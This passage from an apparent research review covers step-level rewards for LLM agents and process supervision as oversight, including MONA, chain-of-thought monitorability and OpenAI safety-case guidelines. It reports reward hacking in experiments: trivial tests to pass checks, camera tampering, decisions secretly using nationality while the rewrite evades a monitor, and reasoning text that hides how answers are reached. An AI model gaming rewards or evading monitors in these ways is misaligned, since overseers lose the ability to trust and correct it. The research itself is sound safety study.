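5. The action's step advantage is its return minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation.
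6. The program adds the step advantage to the rollout's advantage.

Here is one of the paper's examples with invented timings and a reward of 10 for success. Two rollouts visit the same page of search results, one of them twice:

| Action on the results page | What followed | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | bought it in the next turn | 9.5 | +0.81 |
| Open a wrong item | went back, opened the right item, bought it | 8.6 | +0.60 |
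| Go to the next page | never found the item | 0 | −1.41 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. The step advantages come from outcomes, so they are noisy when few rollouts visit a state.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent has up to 50 turns to carry out a household task described in text, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In WebShop, it has up to 15 turns to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. Averaged over three runs, a model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, the rates were 65.0% with GiGPO and 56.8% with GRPO. For a model with 7 billion weights, GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, compared with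 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

The method behind this gain adds almost no computing time. The extra calculations take 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about 363 seconds, which is 0.15%, not the "< 0.002%" stated in the paper.

GiGPO reduces to GRPO when no state recurs. A state visited only once forms a group of one, so its return equals the group average and its step advantage is zero. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups had only one member, partly because untrained policies often revisit the same states. A coding agent that keeps editing files would probably return to an identical state much less often. The step advantages also provide no information about the task when every rollout fails, because every return is then zero apart from small penalties for invalid actions.

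### Scorers trained for agents

Other teams trained a separate model to score each action. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) estimated step values from sampled rollouts and used them to train 3-billion-parameter policies, which beat GPT-4o on ALFWorld. But this is weak evidence that step scores helped, because Feng and colleagues found that a policy half that size, trained using GRPO without step scores, also beat GPT-4o, by 72.8% to 48.0%.

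Xi and colleagues trained their scorer to predict both the chance of success after an action and the change in that chance since the previous action. They calculated the training targets from finished rollouts and the scorer's own predictions, so they did not need to sample completions from every step. Labelling steps with such completions took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and produced worse scorers. The paper's headline claim of over eight times greater compute efficiency applies to choosing among finished rollouts. The team tested the scores as a training reward in only one experiment, using PPO and a 3-billion-weight policy in two simple environments. The scorer did better than other reward models there, but the paper shows this result only as curves.

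*Web-Shepherd* writes a checklist of subgoals for a web task, then scores each action by how much progress it makes on the checklist. When it picked the best of five actions proposed by GPT-4o-mini at each turn, success on 165 web tasks rose from about 24% to 35%. A poor scorer can lower success, as happened when GPT-4o-mini scored actions proposed by GPT-4o and success fell from about 32% to 27%. The team did not train a policy on the scores because of the computation required, and left open whether doing so would make learning more efficient.

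### A ready-made judge of progress

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, a paper dated November 2026, tested step scores directly as a training signal. They did not train the scorer. They used Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that takes a description of a situation and some yes-or-no questions, and returns a probability for each answer. The method works like this:

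1. When a rollout ends, the program sends the decision model the task and a log of every action and its result. The last line of the log gives the outcome.
2. For each action, the decision model returns the probability p that it made progress towards completing the task.
3. The program turns p into a step credit by comparing it with the scores of all actions in the eight rollouts of that task:

credit = (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

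4. It multiplies the credit by a weight w and adds it to the advantage from GRPO or another method.

Suppose the scores for a task average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and w is 1. Picking up a potato that the task requires scores 0.55 and gets a credit of +2.0. Repeating a failed command scores 0.05 and gets −0.5. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, GRPO gives every action in a failed one an advantage of −0.58, but the credit raises the advantage of picking up the potato to +1.42. If all eight fail, GRPO contributes nothing and only the credits provide information about the task.

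Early in training, many groups had no successful rollouts. In the first iteration, this was true of 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. In those nine ALFWorld groups, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in 21% of all steps, but in 93% of the 10% of steps with the highest credit.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 iterations of 128 rollouts each. They added the credit to GRPO, to GiGPO and to GraphGPO, which compares actions using a graph of the states that the rollouts visited. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

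| Training method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with step credit | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with step credit | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with step credit | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

Most figures are averages over three runs, but GRPO had two on WebShop and GraphGPO only one on ALFWorld.

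The gain over GRPO is far too large to be chance. In seen rooms it is 23.7 points, with a 95% interval of 17.3 to 30.3. Fan and colleagues' GRPO runs did worse on ALFWorld than Feng and colleagues' runs, which were evaluated differently, but the gain would still be about 17 points against Feng and colleagues' 72.8%. The lead over GiGPO is clear in unseen rooms, but the leads of 3.7 points in seen rooms and 6.1 points on WebShop could be chance. GiGPO did better on tasks with two objects in seen rooms, solving 81.1% of them compared with 66.7%.

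Training with the credit was also faster. GRPO with the credit reached 80% success on validation tasks by iteration 70, after about 9,000 rollouts. GiGPO took until iteration 120, or about 15,400 rollouts, and plain GRPO did not reach 80% within 150 iterations.

A full run saved less time. On the same hardware, 150 iterations took 8–14% less time than with GRPO and 3–8% less than with GiGPO, because the policy finished its tasks in fewer turns. Scoring took under 2% of the time and cost less than $20 per run. A developer who stopped at 80% would save more. These totals exclude training the decision model.

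A control run suggests that the quality of the judgement matters. It replaced the decision model with a rule that gave 1 to any valid, non-repeated action that had an effect, and 0 to everything else. The policy learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. By iteration 60 it solved 11% of tasks in seen rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% for GRPO with the decision model's credit. Each figure comes from a single run.

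### Browsing instead of buying

On WebShop, the plain version of the method taught the policy to buy less often. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the decision model gave purchases an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all actions. Credit was measured against the overall average, so most purchases got negative credit and most searches got positive credit. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 rollouts within three iterations.

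Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases. With these averages, a purchase that scored 0.15 would get negative credit in the plain version and positive credit in the corrected one. The credits for each kind of action add up to zero within a group, so they can favour one purchase over another but cannot favour searching over buying. They also cut the weight w from 1 to 0.3, because the policy was slow to learn to buy when w was 1.

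A developer can spot the problem before training by checking whether the actions that complete a task score below average. On ALFWorld, these actions scored above average, so the plain version worked. But the correction and the lower weight came from pilot runs on WebShop, so the method needs more adjustment for a new task than "general-purpose" suggests.

### What the scores depend on

The decision model sees the outcome, but on ALFWorld it mostly avoided giving high scores to every action in a successful rollout. Early in one training run, the kind of action explained 39% of the variation in the scores and the outcome only 7%. The team reports no such check for WebShop, where the decision model is instructed to treat the purchased product as the right one to open if the purchase succeeded. Some of the credit on WebShop therefore repeats the outcome, although it still helps show which actions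 led to that outcome.

The instructions also contain human advice. On ALFWorld, they define searching a new place as progress and returning to a searched one without a reason as failure. This advice covers a good part of what the tasks require. Rewording the instructions made little difference in seen rooms but lowered success in unseen rooms from 82.9% to 77.1% at iteration 60. The decision model is closed, and the team does not know what data it was trained on, so nobody outside the company can check whether that data included these well-known benchmarks.

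Adding the credit changes the objective because it rewards each action for its own score, which is not potential-based shaping. A policy could settle on behaviour that the decision model scores highly but that solves fewer tasks. Fan and colleagues found little sign of this in the first 25 iterations of an ALFWorld run, when failed rollouts almost never had a higher average score than the typical successful one. Longer training could still expose a weakness. These runs stopped at 150 updates, and PURE's failures came after more than 250.

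An alternative method from robotics has a stronger guarantee. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a classifier to tell steps in successful rollouts from steps in failed ones, then reward steps that resemble those in successful rollouts. They prove that an idealised version leaves the best policy unchanged if an action always has the same result in the same state. In their experiments, one large robot model learned roughly twice as fast. However, the classifier needs successful rollouts for training, so it offers little help while every attempt fails.

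Both agent benchmarks are small. The WebShop set-up has 1,000 products, and about 91% of the goals used for validation also appear in training. On goals not seen in training, the credit raised success from 69.2% to 77.0% in single runs. This 7.8-point gain is a better guide to performance on new tasks than the 13.1-point gain on the standard split.

### Larger models and software

There is little evidence on larger policies. GiGPO's lead over GRPO was nearly as big with 7 billion weights as with 1.5 billion. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) also used GRPO and GiGPO on models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Xi and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion weights, but only to choose among finished rollouts. Fan and colleagues trained policies of only one size, 1.5 billion weights.

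The gain from step rewards may well shrink with a stronger policy. In the first ALFWorld iteration, 38% of the small policy's actions were invalid or had no effect, and it often went back to places it had already searched. Training with the step-level credit quickly reduced the share of invalid or ineffective actions, to 6% by iteration 17, but did not reduce the return visits. A more capable model makes fewer of these mistakes and succeeds more often from the start, so it can already learn more from the outcome reward.

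None of these studies trained a policy on software engineering, where rollouts are long and checks are slow. Step scores could save more time there, but good ones would be harder to produce. On ALFWorld, the decision model received at most 400 characters of each result, while a failed test can print thousands. The model would also have to score steps such as reading a file, whose usefulness may become clear only 30 turns later.

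If a test fails, the agent edits a file and the test then passes, the edit may have fixed the problem, or a server may have come back online. Zhang proves that when hidden conditions like the server's status matter, even a complete log of the text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. A developer could find out by restoring the same state and trying both the action and an alternative, but that again requires extra rollouts.

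Zhang's survey lists 31 core methods for agents or for a mix of agents and reasoning, and by design does not rank their results. The most useful missing experiment would train the same large policy on software tasks with and without step scores, using the same total computation for each run.

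## Step feedback as a form of oversight, 2022–2026

Some researchers recommend step feedback for safety, whether or not it speeds up training. A person who cannot tell whether a 30-year forecast will come true may still be able to judge whether one of its assumptions is reasonable. Rewarding a model for approved steps also reduces the reward it can get by making a bad result look good.

### The case for supervising process

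Stuhlmüller and Byun set out this argument in 2022 for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a scale. At one end, developers train a whole system to produce good final results. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people understand and train a component for each step, using feedback on that step. To answer questions, for example, one network could learn to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarise them.

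People often trust a result because they trust the steps that produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though they had not seen similar telescopes succeed.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for building AI in this way. First, for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and much theoretical research, the outcome arrives too late to train on, if it arrives at all. Developers who can train only on outcomes will therefore make faster progress on tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos. Second, a trainer judges outcomes by a measure, such as a rating or a sensor reading, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the task.

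Stuhlmüller and Byun were less sure that process-based systems could compete. Training a whole system for one metric nearly always improves that metric, but it gradually erodes the separate roles of the parts. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that blurred its parts' roles. A commenter on Ought's post replied that the people running it would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome anyway. Another suggested using limited human supervision to specify the outcome better. DeepSeek's recent work on checkable tasks is closer to that suggestion than to Ought's plan.

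### Whether safer supervision costs performance

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argued that step supervision had a negative alignment tax, because their process reward model was both safer in principle and better at choosing solutions. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt step supervision, but said nobody knew how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics.

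"Let's Verify Step by Step" offers little evidence from outside mathematics. Its recent exams included 45 physics questions and 60 chemistry questions. The process reward model beat a majority vote by about two questions in physics and five in chemistry, and beat the outcome reward model by about four and seven. Choosing among finished answers also does not measure the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost by using a safer method, on a policy trained with step rewards.

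Later training experiments found gains of a few points when developers combined step scores with answer checks, again mostly in mathematics. Training on step scores alone often led to reward hacking. The tax may therefore be negative for short mathematical solutions, but the safety argument matters least there because a program can check the answer. For policy advice or long-range forecasts, the tax is hard to measure because there is no reliable outcome on which to compare the two methods.

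### MONA: optimising one step ahead

Rewarding steps does not by itself stop a policy from planning for a later reward. Standard reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the rewards that follow, so an early step can still pay off by making later steps easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, removed this incentive. If γ is the discount factor, the two methods train the action at step t on different quantities:

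ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic because the current action gets no credit for later rewards. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover, and the program earns the share of those tests it passes. With invented scores:

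| Tests written in the first step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Correct and thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on the sum, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains that step on 0.9 in both cases, so it does not favour trivial tests. It favours thorough tests only if the overseer's approval takes coverage into account.

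Farquhar and colleagues tried this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. To leave room for improvement, they told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same step rewards for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured reward than MONA but produced worse programs, which did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

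The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application without the nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the synthetic data, cash flow predicted the recorded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The models trained with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning both learned to avoid the monitor's penalty. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality, and the ordinarily trained model scored higher. When the team changed only the nationality in the original applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

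The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third task was a simple grid game in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole but could score twice by tampering with the camera that ends the game. An agent that optimised one step ahead did the task properly. Tampering became more likely as the team increased the number of steps ahead that the agent optimised (the horizon). With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without tampering at some horizons. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, so the test does not show how to obtain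 good approval.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task that broke this rule: a frozen model finished each attempt, and the frozen model's decision determined the approval. Nationality began to influence the decisions again. Training now rewarded the model for steering the frozen model, though no longer for cooperating with its future self.

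This rules out many of the step scores developed to make training more efficient. *Math-Shepherd*, VinePPO and Fan and colleagues' decision model all use outcomes to score steps, and MONA has to exclude that information. If the outcome measure is faulty, these methods carry the fault back to earlier steps.

Potential-based shaping is no safer, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the reward is faulty, that policy may be the one the developer wants to avoid. MONA, by contrast, is designed to change which policy is best.

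Overseers can decide whether to approve an action in several ways. The most cautious is to ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. They can also predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, which allows plans they could recognise as good but not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Having a research team or a prediction market make the prediction allows more ambitious plans, but the predictors might forecast a high reward without mentioning that the agent would earn it by cheating.

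### What MONA gives up

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA can still exceed human performance, since people can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised. But it gives up strategies that nobody understands, including good ones.

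The experiments don't show how large this loss would be in practice. The team designed all three tasks so that reward hacking earned more reward, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. On a long task with a reliable answer check, looking only one step ahead could greatly reduce performance while preventing very little reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve how reward hacking is monitored.

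MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. A model could write a program that just contains the expected outputs in the programming task, or flatter the user in conversation. It can still earn reward by persuading the overseer that an action is useful, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Removing the incentive for longer schemes also doesn't remove habits the model learned elsewhere in training.

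### Approving the text and approving the process

The safety case assumes that a grader who approves a reasoning step is approving part of how the model reached its answer. But a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, may not show how it reached that answer. Researchers call the text faithful if it captures the model's underlying reasoning without leaving out significant parts. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* treats full faithfulness as an open question. In the loan experiment, the ordinarily trained model produced rewritten applications that drew almost no penalty, although its decisions depended on nationality.

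How much this matters depends on why someone wants the step approved. If every line of a mathematical proof is valid, the conclusion holds, however the network produced it. But a list of sensible reasons for a loan decision does not show that the decision was based on them.

This objection applies less to Ought's original proposal than to a PRM, because the proposal relied on separate parts with limited computation and little hidden memory, so less could happen unobserved. Lightman and colleagues cited the proposal when they wrote that process supervision directly rewards "an aligned chain-of-thought", but their PRM graded text from a single large network, so some of the safety in Ought's design did not carry over.

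Reasoning text can still be useful evidence when it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring* found that an ordinary language model with suitable instructions was very effective at spotting reward hacking in another model's reasoning. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict features of an agent's behaviour. According to its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at current scales does not seem to reduce monitorability much. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several organisations call monitorability a useful but fragile opportunity and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

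Rewarding the reasoning text can make it a less reliable record of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on it.

### Grading the reasoning or relying on it

Safety researchers can train a model's written reasoning towards steps that people endorse, or they can leave it alone and read it for signs of trouble, but it is hard to do both. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* favoured the first approach, describing process-oriented learning as perhaps the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

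A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Chain of thought monitorability* recalled this as the consensus among safety researchers a couple of years earlier. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, disagreed. He remembered perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind who favoured process rewards for safety reasons, and many at OpenAI who wanted to avoid them, also for safety, to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning. Shah still favours process-based training, but mainly for long tasks with vague goals. He does not object to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers.

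OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for the documentation OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation. One guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

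This conflicts with some uses of step scores but not with others:

| Use of step scores | What the scorer reads | Conflict with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| PRM as a training reward, as in PURE | the reasoning | yes |
| PRM that chooses among finished answers | the reasoning | no, unless the chosen answers become training data |
| Credit from completions, as in VinePPO | final answers only | no |
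| Scores for an agent's actions, as in Fan and colleagues' method | actions and their results | no |

VinePPO changes the model's reasoning, as every outcome reward does. But no grader judges the content of that reasoning, so the model is not directly rewarded for reasoning that looks good.

For agents, the conflict is easier to avoid, because a grader can judge a command or a purchase without reading the reasoning behind it. OpenAI described two main classes of alignment training in practical use in September 2026, one of which includes evaluating a model's actions, usually with another AI system. MONA would also work with steps like these. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain each action to the overseer before the overseer rates it. A developer could grade that explanation and leave the private reasoning ungraded, though this would give the agent another way to win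 undeserved approval.

The separation can fail by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during part of their training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

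A grader that sees only actions can approve a reasonable action taken for a bad reason, such as a test that an agent runs to find out how its work will be scored. A monitor that reads the agent's ungraded reasoning may notice this, provided the text stays informative. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it measures monitorability during training and again before deployment.
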